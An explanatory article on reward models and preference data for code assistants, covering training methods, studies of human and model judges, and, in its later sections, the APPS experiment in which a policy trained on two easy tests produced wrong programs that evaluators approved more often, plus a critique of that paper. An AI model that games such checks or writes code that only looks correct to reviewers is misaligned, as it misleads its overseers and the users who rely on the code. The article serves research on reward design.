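# Training reward models for code assistants: debugging, code explanation and technical reasoning as preference targets

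## What a reward model judges when a programmer asks for help

A reward model is trained to score an AI system's answers. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, which predicts how a judge would rate that answer. Developers of language models need one because training involves far more answers than people could read. Judges rate a sample of answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When the judges are people, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

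Programmers ask an assistant to write programs, but also to find bugs, explain strange functions, review a colleague's changes and check a design argument for flaws. A computer can check a program by running it and comparing its output with the correct output. For the other requests, someone has to decide what makes one answer better than another. The preference target is the quality that these judgements should capture, though a judge can easily reward something else.

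### One bug, three replies

Suppose a programmer pastes this Python function into a chat and complains that the averages come out too high:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) - 1)
```

The function divides by one less than the number of items, so for the list 2, 4, 6 it returns 6 instead of the mean, 4.

Reply A changes that one line so that the function divides by `len(xs)`, and explains in two sentences why the subtraction was wrong. Reply B replaces the body of the function with eight lines, including a loop, a running total and a counter. It passes every test, though one line would have been enough. Reply C is long, fluent and confident, but it wrongly attributes the bug to integer division and doesn't fix it.

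Reply C doesn't fit the bug, because throwing away a fraction makes a positive number smaller and this function returns numbers that are too big. But Python 2 did throw away the fraction when dividing one whole number by another, so the reply sounds plausible, and readers may miss the mistake unless they stop to think about it.

### From pairs to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. Comparisons are popular because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good answer themselves. The three replies above make three pairs (A against B, A against C, B against C).

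To turn pairs into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets it out as follows. Every answer has a hidden strength r, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

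The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the whole answer into one number. Training adjusts that model so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives Reply A a score of 1.2 and Reply C a score of 0.4, and the judge preferred A. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts with probability σ(0.8) = 0.69 that a judge prefers A, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Training then pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the judge had preferred C, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores more than twice as hard in the other direction.

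Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to 69 in 100 judges preferring A. It measures how reliably A wins, not how much better A is or why it won. If two thirds of the judges skim and are fooled by Reply C, the best-fitting reward model will score C above A, and that ranking is correct by the standard it was trained on.

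### From the score to the assistant

The model being trained is called the policy. In the standard recipe, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. For years the usual algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO needs a second large model to estimate the expected score, so that it can judge whether an answer did better than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant that saves computation by dropping the second model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each answer is therefore rewarded or penalized only for how its score compares with the others in its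 group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for every question.

Both methods also penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so a policy that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model misjudges. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing better at the intended task. If the reward model overrates long, confident explanations, reinforcement learning will train the policy to write them. The penalty slows this down, but it can't fix a reward model that already misjudged ordinary answers. In one version of their method, the DeepSeekMath team also kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers, with a tenth of the training data drawn from earlier rounds, on the grounds that an old reward model may no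 longer be able to supervise the current policy.

DPO (direct preference optimization), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Their starting point is a piece of algebra. For any reward function, one can write down the policy that best trades reward against drift, and one can also run the formula backwards and read the reward off the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the request x

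Here π is the policy, π_ref the model it started from, y the answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The leftover term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same request. Substituting the rest into the loss above gives a loss on the policy itself, so the developer can train directly on the pairs without a separate reward model. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the starting model and the rejected answer less probable. Bad labels still matter, because a pair that prefers C to A now directly trains the assistant to write C.

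### What programmers ask for

This matters because people seem to want something other than new code most of the time. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the most common specific request was to understand existing code or behaviour, at 18.2% of prompts. Operations in the version-control system git made up 12.6%, and writing new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. Another 31.5% fell into a catch-all category, so these shares are rough. Anthropic found much the same when it surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who named debugging and understanding code as their most frequent uses of its model Claude.

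*SWE-chat* has no separate figure for design questions, but *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) sorted 376 design tasks that developers had brought to ChatGPT. In about 32% of them, developers wanted knowledge, such as what a particular design pattern is. In 24% they wanted a recommendation, and in 14% they presented a design and wanted its flaws found. In the other 30% they wanted code that fits a design, which is the only one of these four kinds of answer that a computer can run.

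A good answer looks different for each of five kinds of request. New code should do what the programmer asked. A debugging answer should find and fix the real cause, preferably without disturbing the rest of the code. A review should report the real faults without inventing any. An explanation should be true and clear to the person who asked. Reasoning about a design should weigh the options soundly, but evidence of whether it did may appear only months later, when the system has to grow.

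Real conversations mix these kinds of help. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025) examined 155 uses of ChatGPT in code changes that projects had accepted. One use needed two labels because ChatGPT had both explained some code and corrected the schedule on which a job ran. A single score for that answer has to cover the explanation and the fix, even if only one of them is right. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in programming editors, found that about 12% of review requests came with requests to modify code further, and about 9% came with a description of something going wrong.

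A finding from the same study bears directly on Reply C. Developers who wanted an error diagnosed mostly reported symptoms and pasted machine output, leaving the assistant to find the cause in the code. This is a sensible way to use an assistant, but it means the person rating the diagnosis often doesn't yet know what it should be.

### Who or what can judge the replies

Training for code generation relies mainly on tests. A unit-test reward is given when a program passes a set of automatic tests, so it measures functional correctness, meaning whether the program does what the programmer asked. Of the three replies, A and B each receive 1 and C receives 0. When GRPO treats them as a group, A and B each get an advantage of +0.71 and C gets −1.41. The policy learns to avoid C, which is useful, but it learns nothing about the difference between a one-line fix and an eight-line rewrite. A would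 also have received the same reward if its explanation had been nonsense.

Tests also catch only the bugs their inputs expose. The broken function would pass a test that averages two zeros, because zero divided by any other number is still zero. Good tests are also hard to get, and *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a study of reward models for code, lists the obstacles. Developers need a source of tests, and methods that use language models to write them often rely on circular agreement among the models' own outputs and produce brittle or wrong tests. The code also has to run without outside dependencies, and very little real code does. Other automatic signals have flaws too. For instance, a reward for code that compiles can go wrong when part of the logic runs at compile time.

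Human voters can react to anything on the screen, including everything that a test leaves out. But a vote records only which answer a reader liked better at the moment of reading, and the reader doesn't have to run the code. A hurried reader may well choose Reply C because it is the longest, sounds like an expert, and gives an explanation about integer division that many programmers half remember. The reward model would then receive a label that ranks the answer that fixed nothing above the answer that fixed the bug.

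An expert can do better if given enough time to run each reply, read each changed line and check the explanation against the code. That expert has grounds to put A first, B second and C last. If the expert awards 1, 0.5 and 0, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.22, B zero and C −1.22, so training pushes the policy toward the small, explained fix. But an expert told to judge only whether the code works will tie A and B, just as the tests did, and will cost much more.

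A language model can play the same role when a developer prompts it to score or compare answers, a setup called an LLM judge. It can read the edit and the explanation together, in as many cases as the developer can pay for, so it is the obvious candidate for judging text that no test can check. But according to Paul and colleagues, general-purpose language models tend to be poorly calibrated judges of code when they have no reference solution to compare with. This weakness is worrying here because a programmer who asks for help rarely has a reference solution to offer.

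Commits, the saved changes in a project's history, record judgements that people have already made. When a maintainer merges a change, the new version of the file can serve as the chosen answer and the old one as the rejected answer. Paul and colleagues mined such pairs at scale to train reward models on readability, speed, memory use and security as well as correctness. A merged commit is evidence that someone responsible for the code accepted the change, but it is weaker evidence about our three replies. The history of the `mean` function would contain the broken line and the repaired line, but probably not a rewrite that the maintainer turned down for being too long. It would contain nothing like Reply C, because an explanation that changes no code produces no commit.

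Users also give feedback through what they do next. They may keep the edit, undo it, or come back an hour later with the same wrong average. This behaviour can reveal a problem with Reply C that a quick vote missed, but a programmer who keeps Reply B may not have looked at it closely.

### Votes and tests in an early experiment

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) trained reward models, which it called preference models, and used votes and tests in separate experiments. The first experiment began by training the models on 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ordered by votes, along with preference data from Reddit and Wikipedia edits. It then checked whether this preliminary training helped the models learn other preferences, in summaries, in choosing the sensible ending of a short passage and in questions of ethics. None of these checks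 involved code, so the experiment doesn't show whether votes teach a model to recognise correct programs.

The second experiment did test for correctness, using about 500,000 Python functions with unit tests to separate the correct from the incorrect. Across the paper, learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitating good examples. But on code, where the tests supplied only a pass or a fail, learning to discriminate brought little gain over imitation. The curves for the rankings also did not rise steadily, as those of a dependable scorer should, and the researchers called this a failure of robustness.

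## Developers' votes on answers and on running programs

The Stack Exchange votes in that early experiment showed which answers people liked, but nobody checked whether those answers were right. Later researchers asked people to compare coding answers under more controlled conditions. Their studies differ in how long people looked at the answers, whether they could run the code, and whether anyone knew the right answer beforehand. These differences affect what a reward model can learn from the labels.

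### Readers prefer clear answers

Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, compared answers from an early version of ChatGPT with answers that programmers had written on Stack Overflow. They recruited 30 Java developers, 20 of whom had only one or two years of experience with the language, and gave each of them ten questions. Each question came with two unlabeled answers, one from ChatGPT and the other the accepted or most popular answer on Stack Overflow. The developers rated each answer's correctness, compared the two for readability and informativeness, and then picked the one they preferred. The task took 30 to 40 minutes, or three to four minutes per pair of answers.

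Of the 32 questions, 18 asked for code, seven for an improvement to working code, four for an explanation of a concept and only two for help with a bug. The remaining question fit none of these groups.

The developers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 203 of 300 ratings. To find out why, Kabir and colleagues correlated these preferences with the other ratings. Preferring ChatGPT's answer correlated at 0.26 with rating it correct, 0.70 with finding it more readable and 0.73 with finding it more informative. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, so preference shared about 7% of its variation with correctness and about half with each of the others.

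Developers may care whether an answer works even though their preferences correlated only weakly with correctness. They rated ChatGPT's answers correct 231 times out of 300 and incorrect only 29 times, and Kabir and colleagues suggest that with so few incorrect answers, correctness can't explain much of the choice between answers. A bigger problem is that the developers judged correctness themselves. If a fluent mistake fooled a developer, it counted as a correct answer that the developer preferred, which raised the correlation. The link between preference and actual correctness could therefore be even weaker than 0.26.

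All 30 developers saw both debugging questions, but they reached no majority on whether either Stack Overflow answer was correct, even though the site's users had accepted each answer or voted it to the top. Two questions are too few to prove anything.

Kabir and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 48 Java files from real projects and asked it to make changes that the projects' developers had already made. It got 22 right. A system can therefore win two thirds of its comparisons with human experts and still fail at more than half of the maintenance work. This doesn't show that developers had been voting for wrong answers, because the maintenance tasks were different and harder.

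### Careful comparison is slow and still misses things

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how often people pick the better of two programs, using pairs for which a machine could determine which was better. In 660 pairs, one program passed a large set of tests and the other failed. In 352 pairs, one program needed fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, an automatic security analyser had found a vulnerability in only one program.

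Eighteen developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, labelled the pairs. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. If the majority called the two programs equal, Liu and colleagues counted the verdict as half right, which makes the headline scores a little hard to interpret. The last column below, calculated from the other two, excludes these undecided pairs.

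| Quality compared | Score | No winner chosen | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% |

The developers seldom picked the vulnerable program, but in nearly three quarters of the security pairs they saw no difference between it and the safe one. None reported low confidence on any of the three qualities. For a reward model, these ties are almost as bad as wrong labels, because without a winner it can learn nothing about security from them. Some of the ties may have been reasonable, since an analyser's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. On efficiency the developers were wrong more often, choosing the slower program about one time in five.

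These labels were expensive. Three developers judged each pair, spending an average of 7.8 minutes each, so each label took more than 23 minutes of work. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage, which few experienced programmers would accept.

Even at this pace, three people can overlook the same thing, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. One task was to write a function that splits a string at spaces or commas and counts the lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers missed the word "lower-case", which every language model in the comparison caught.

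The models made the opposite mistake. On a task about palindromes, the developers consistently chose the right program, while two leading models of the time reported faults it didn't have and chose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues think that people tend to miss details such as edge cases, whereas models focus on one fragment and miss how the whole function works. In 2024 the developers were well ahead on correctness, with the best model scoring 68.9%. Newer models may have closed that gap, but this wouldn't make the developers any better at noticing vulnerabilities.

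Liu and colleagues also asked developers which of two programs they would use, a looser question that is closer to the one people answer on a voting site. They had three developers compare two solutions to each of 309 programming tasks. After removing ties and conflicting verdicts, they had only 145 pairs left.

### High agreement among paid annotators

Most developers of reward models need thousands of labels, and they often hire annotators to get them. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia released 8,857 pairs of coding answers as part of a general collection of about 40,000 pairs. They took requests from conversations shared by ChatGPT users and had 17 other language models answer them. Three to five people with work experience in software engineering compared each pair, scoring it from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second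 is much better) and justifying the score in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. The guidelines covered the usual qualities and also whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 among these annotators after cleaning the data, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They credit the cleaning with part of this high agreement. They dropped every pair for which an annotator had declared both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three verdicts closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

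Suppose five annotators compare Reply A, the one-line repair of the `mean` function, with Reply C, the confident explanation that repairs nothing. Three like the explanation and give C scores of 2, 2 and 1. The other two run the code, see that C doesn't work, and give −2 and −3. The procedure keeps the first three scores, averages and rounds them, and records a score of 2 in favour of C. Discarding the other two scores raises the reported agreement, but it removes the judgments of the only annotators who found the problem.

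Annotators may be right more often than this. Training a reward model on their labels and testing it on pairs with known correct answers is one way to check. Wang and colleagues did this with the code labels alone, and the model did poorly. It chose the correct program in 65.5% of the code pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark for models used as judges. Guessing would get about 50%. The same starting model judged code better when trained on the collection's science and mathematics labels instead, scoring 68.5% on RM-Bench and 66.7% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench scores differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies only about 42 coding pairs, so the gap there amounts to five pairs. The gap on RM-Bench is smaller but in the same direction.

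Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels measured something different from the benchmarks. Both benchmarks reward only correctness, while the team's annotators had also weighed comments and style. Another RM-Bench result fits this explanation. Across all its subjects, the reward model trained on code labels was right 94.0% of the time when the correct answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the model was right only 52.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

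The labels still have some use, because people have to maintain code after it first runs and comments help them do it. Wang and colleagues propose combining the labels with data that measures correctness, which seems sensible.

They also got much better results from generative reward models, which write a critique before they give a score. One reached 76.2% on the JudgeBench coding pairs after training on the full collection. But another reached 81.0% after training on an older Nvidia collection that left out coding requests, so most of the models' ability to judge code probably came from the reasoning model the researchers started with.

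### Letting voters run the programs

If readers are easily impressed by code that doesn't work, one remedy is to run it for them. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website that does this. A user types a request, and two anonymous language models each write a program. The site installs whatever the programs need, runs them in isolated environments and shows the results side by side. It shows them only after both programs have finished, because people might otherwise favour the faster one. A result may be a web page, a game, a chart or plain text. Users can click around in it, change the code and run it again, or ask both models for improvements. They then vote for one of the models, for a tie, or for "both bad", and only afterwards learn which models wrote the programs.

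This would expose Reply C at once, because anyone who ran it would see that the average was still too high.

The site opened in February 2025 with ten models, and in five months it collected about 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to add votes. For their analysis, they kept only conversations that had at least two rounds and in which code ran, which left 4,731 votes. This filter probably removes many careless votes, but it also removes every conversation that consisted purely of explanation or advice. Users mostly asked the models to make new things. Web design made up 36% of requests, and none of the six topics the researchers used to sort them was debugging or code explanation.

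To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 of these conversations again. They ran every program and had up to ten minutes for each decision. One expert agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The original voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, which is good evidence that they voted with some care. However, the experts used the same method as the voters, so they will also have missed any kind of defect that trying out a program can't expose.

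The site's records of how people used the programs are less encouraging. In 72% of the recorded sessions, users interacted with the program for 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than two minutes. These times don't include reading the code, and one vote may involve several sessions, so they can't be compared directly with the 7.8 minutes that Liu and colleagues measured. But they suggest that many voters try the main feature and move on. Zhuo and colleagues describe one user who asked for an event planner, filled in the form to create a test event, and then complained that the page looked boring and asked for more emojis and colour.

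### Predicting votes with and without the output

Zhuo and colleagues turned the 4,731 votes into a benchmark called BigCodeReward, which measures how well a language model can predict them. The model acts as a judge and chooses the first program, the second, or a tie. It is tested once with only the request and the code, and once with the printed output, any error messages and a screenshot of each result as well. The researchers tested 15 judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and the table gives the accuracy of four of them without and with the output.

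| Task type | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 61.6 → 65.8 | 59.1 → 62.4 | 57.4 → 60.3 | 60.0 → 42.9 |
| Games | 58.8 → 68.8 | 58.1 → 66.2 | 59.2 → 65.0 | 60.0 → 47.0 |
| Creative coding | 67.1 → 71.6 | 64.5 → 67.4 | 64.7 → 64.2 | 65.5 → 45.0 |
| Diagrams | 56.4 → 76.5 | 55.0 → 71.8 | 55.0 → 67.8 | 49.7 → 39.2 |
| Scientific computing | 57.4 → 63.7 | 52.7 → 59.9 | 52.5 → 58.4 | 54.8 → 46.6 |
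| Problem solving | 52.2 → 63.1 | 52.0 → 57.9 | 45.2 → 54.5 | 50.7 → 54.5 |
| All votes | 58.7 → 66.2 | 56.7 → 62.3 | 54.7 → 60.0 | 57.3 → 46.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges predicted the votes better when they saw the output. Those thirteen gained an average of about 14 points on diagrams, where it is hard to picture the result from the code. They gained about 7 points on scientific computing and on problem solving, 5 on games, and 3 on web design and creative coding. In Zhuo and colleagues' figures, the gains were smallest in creative coding, where GPT-4.1 and two other judges did slightly worse with the output than without it, although they single out problem solving as an area of smaller gains.

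The two exceptions were both InternVL3 models. The larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8% overall and the smaller one from 55.9% to 48.0%. Both got worse on five of the six task types but improved on problem solving, where the output is often just text, so the models may have misinterpreted the screenshots.

The best judge agreed with the votes only 66.2% of the time, well below the experts, partly because the judges had less information than the voters. They saw a screenshot of each program's starting state, while the voters could press the buttons. The judges' instructions also included the code, the output and the screenshot, but not any explanation the model had written around the code.

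These gains on BigCodeReward show only that the judge agrees with the voters more often. If users choose the prettier of two pages and overlook that it doesn't save their data, a judge that can see both pages will learn to make the same choice, and its accuracy will go up.

Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models by the votes of users who had run the programs, then compared this ranking with others. The rank correlation was 0.68 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the text of the answers, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs by running tests. The comparisons covered ten models at most, so these figures are uncertain, and the researchers attribute the weaker correlation to BigCodeBench's restriction to Python. Still, the figures suggest that the votes of people who ran the programs are closer to the votes of people who read them than to test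 results.

### What a running program doesn't reveal

A trial run, like a unit test, exposes a bug only if someone tries an input that triggers it. Suppose a program fails on one input in a hundred and each voter tries three inputs. Only about 3% of voters will see it fail. Suppose also that the program looks nicer than a correct one, so 70% of the voters who notice nothing wrong prefer it, while everyone who sees the failure votes against it. The faulty program still wins 68% of the votes. A reward model fitted to these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula will score it about 0.75 higher than the correct program, compared with 0.85 higher if it had no fault.

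The fault therefore lowers the program's score by a tenth of a point, and a policy trained against that score would have little reason to avoid it. More votes don't help, because they only make the estimate of 0.75 more precise. Rare failures can also have ordinary causes. Reply A, the best of the three repairs, divides by zero if the list is empty, and testing it on 2, 4, 6 won't reveal this.

Security holes are harder to see because exposing one usually takes an input that no ordinary user would type. A login page that lets an attacker run database commands through the password field can look and behave exactly like a safe one in normal use. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study were looking for security problems and spent about nine minutes on each pair, but still judged most pairs equal. BigCodeArena's users were not asked to look for them. They could also judge particular qualities,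 but the ones that Zhuo and colleagues list, such as correctness, efficiency and interface design, don't include security.

A false explanation is the hardest error to catch with this kind of check, as it is with unit tests, because it doesn't change what the program does. Of these studies, only Kabir and colleagues' looked separately at requests for explanations. Developers chose ChatGPT's answer to those questions in 83% of their ratings, more than for any other kind of question, and found it more informative in 80%. Again, the same developers judged whether the explanations were true. To learn whether such votes favour true explanations, researchers would have to mix in explanations they knew were false, much as Liu and colleagues did with programs that failed their tests.

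## Training against a quick human check: the APPS experiment and its re-examination

The studies of votes and comparisons asked people to judge existing programs. Training a policy on such judgements changes the programs it writes, and mistakes that judges tend to overlook may become more common. To look for this effect, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model against a reward that imitates a hurried human check, then had people judge programs from before and after the training. People approved noticeably more of the later programs, although hardly any more were correct.

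The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. A year later, the conference's blog track published a critique reporting major bugs in the paper's experiments. Most of the critique concerns the reading-comprehension half of the paper, so its consequences for the programming half are not immediately clear.

### A reward made of two easy tests

For the programming half, Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. Each problem comes with a description, a reference solution and about 34 unit tests, which people wrote without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Wen and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model for code, trained it to imitate reference solutions, and then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

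Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote the reward by hand. In a pilot study, they found that their evaluators often judged a program by writing simple tests for it, 2.4 on average, and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers. To imitate this, they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

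Choosing tests this way makes it easy for incorrect programs to be rewarded. Suppose the model writes 100 programs for a problem, of which 35 are correct and 70 pass the two easiest tests. Half of the rewarded programs are then wrong, yet they get the same reward as the correct ones. Training could raise the average reward from 0.70 to 1 just by getting the other 30 programs to pass those two tests, without producing any more correct programs.

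Yet Wen and colleagues found that this reward, based on two easy tests, correlated with human verdicts at 0.59. That was almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49). A developer who validates a reward by its agreement with people would probably accept this one.

### Ten students with ten minutes

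Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and had each practise on ten programs. They dropped those who were careless or cheated, for instance by submitting answers that read like ChatGPT's, and kept ten evaluators. All ten were experienced in Python, and some had done competitive programming.

An evaluator saw a problem and one program, without knowing which model had written it, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it on their own inputs. This was a more careful check than the quick trials on BigCodeArena.

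The evaluators chose one of five answers, from certainly wrong to certainly correct, and Wen and colleagues counted the top two as approval. A correct verdict paid $9 with full confidence and $4 with moderate confidence. A wrong verdict paid $1 with full confidence and $2 with moderate confidence, and "unsure" paid $2. Claiming full confidence therefore always earned the most on average, since even a guess with a 50% chance of being right would earn $5, compared with $3 for moderate confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as probabilities. The evaluators still had a clear incentive to reach the right verdict.

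### More approval, hardly any more correct programs

After training, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of that rise could come from a different mix of right and wrong programs. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared approval rates on just the problems that both models had failed, roughly 100 of the 250 in the study. Evaluators approved 29.6% of the starting model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the trained model's, an increase of 18.3 percentage points in the false positive rate.

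The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they weren't putting in less effort. Yet nine of the ten made more mistakes than before. Ten people is a small sample, though, and a statistical test on their individual error rates gives p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. When they wrongly accepted one of the trained model's programs, they were mostly 75% confident rather than 100%, perhaps because they knew that the problems were hard.

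Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which a program earned the reward only if it passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false positive rate, measured on 160 of the problems, rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The control is in an appendix, but it is some of the best evidence in the paper. It suggests that the easy tests, more than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

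### Why the programs were harder to judge

The most direct change was that wrong programs now worked on simple inputs. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

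Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the reward favours programs that handle simple inputs, and those programs pass because evaluators try simple inputs. This explanation doesn't require the model to have learned anything about evaluators. The result for reward design is much the same either way, but "learning to mislead" may suggest more cunning than the experiment can establish.

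The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which no longer caught the mistakes. The programs contained fewer of the obvious weak spots that evaluators looked for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list. It is harder to see why two easy tests would make code less readable, and the critique matters most for programming on this point.

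### What the re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on the original paper by repeating it with AI feedback. The researchers started with its reading task, QuALITY, in which a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long story and argues for its choice. At first they reproduced the simulated result, with reward going up and accuracy slightly down. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, which led them to inspect the code.

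The re-examination found two major bugs. The first was that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the cut stories with the originals and judged that 86 to 89% of the cut ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The second bug was that the reward model didn't see the story at all. Because the policy usually couldn't know the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

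Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with about 50% in the original, and the reward hacking disappeared.

This rerun covered one of the paper's three settings, the one with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. It didn't include QuALITY with the paper's other reward model, though that model wasn't given the story either, and it didn't repeat any of the human evaluations.

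In a further run, Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. They nonetheless write in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, which is more than their results show. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or the original prompts must have contributed to the hacking. They reply that an effect that disappears after either change is fragile, which seems fair.

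### How much of this applies to programming

Neither of the major bugs affects the APPS experiment, because its reward came from running tests rather than from a reward model's estimate of correctness. Chandna and colleagues raise two smaller objections. The code limited both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens, which cut off about 30% of the descriptions according to one passage of the critique and about 35% according to another. A policy trained on incomplete descriptions may add branches for cases that the missing text might have specified. If the grader ignores everything after the first 384 tokens of a program, training may also favor dense code. Either effect could have made the programs less readable, even if the easy tests played no part.

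Chandna and colleagues did no new training on APPS. They measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%, close to the original figure, and counted how many descriptions were too long. In the version of their critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the two objections explained most of the effect in programming.

The control run with all the tests supports Wen and colleagues on this. They mention no change to the token limits for that run. If the limits were the same, the policy was under the same pressure to write dense code, yet people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones much less often. Correctness also improved, so the limits hadn't made the problems impossible to learn from. The limits may still have exaggerated the effect, particularly on readability. Wen and colleagues have released the trained model publicly, so other researchers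 could rerun the human evaluation or check how often the model's programs hit the limit.

The LessWrong version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that they deliberately used flawed rewards to simulate flawed supervision, and that they never prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They point out that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford the long contexts that the largest laboratories use. For programming, they meant to simulate the limited time evaluators have to write tests.

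This is a reasonable defence of the two-test reward, which the paper describes openly. It works less well for the truncation. As Chandna and colleagues note, the paper doesn't mention the truncation, and readers who were told that the pipeline was standard RLHF had no reason to expect it.

The two sides agree on more than the critique's abstract suggests. Chandna and colleagues think it is clearly true that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from their users. But they doubt that the original paper can show how strong the effect is in ordinary training on annotators' labels.

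### Easy tests and learned reward models

The APPS experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit a reward made of two easy tests, and that people who make a similar check will then approve more wrong programs. It does not show that a reward model learned from human preferences will mislead its judges, because no human verdict on a program went into the training reward. The paper's only learned reward models were in the QuALITY experiments, where the rerun removed the effect for one of them and the other had the same information missing.

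A reward model trained on the students' verdicts might do better or worse than the two tests. It would have access to the code, and by averaging over many evaluators it might learn to recognise faults that any one of them would miss. But it would also learn from the students' mistakes, including their approval of nearly a third of the starting model's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues' experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

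Even the narrower claim depends on which tests the reward uses. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models on 250 short Python tasks, rewarding them with either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 100. Nothing else differed between the runs. In the first model's runs, the original tests rewarded 2,821 answers that failed the larger set. Zhang examined all of them and confirmed that about 48% were wrong.

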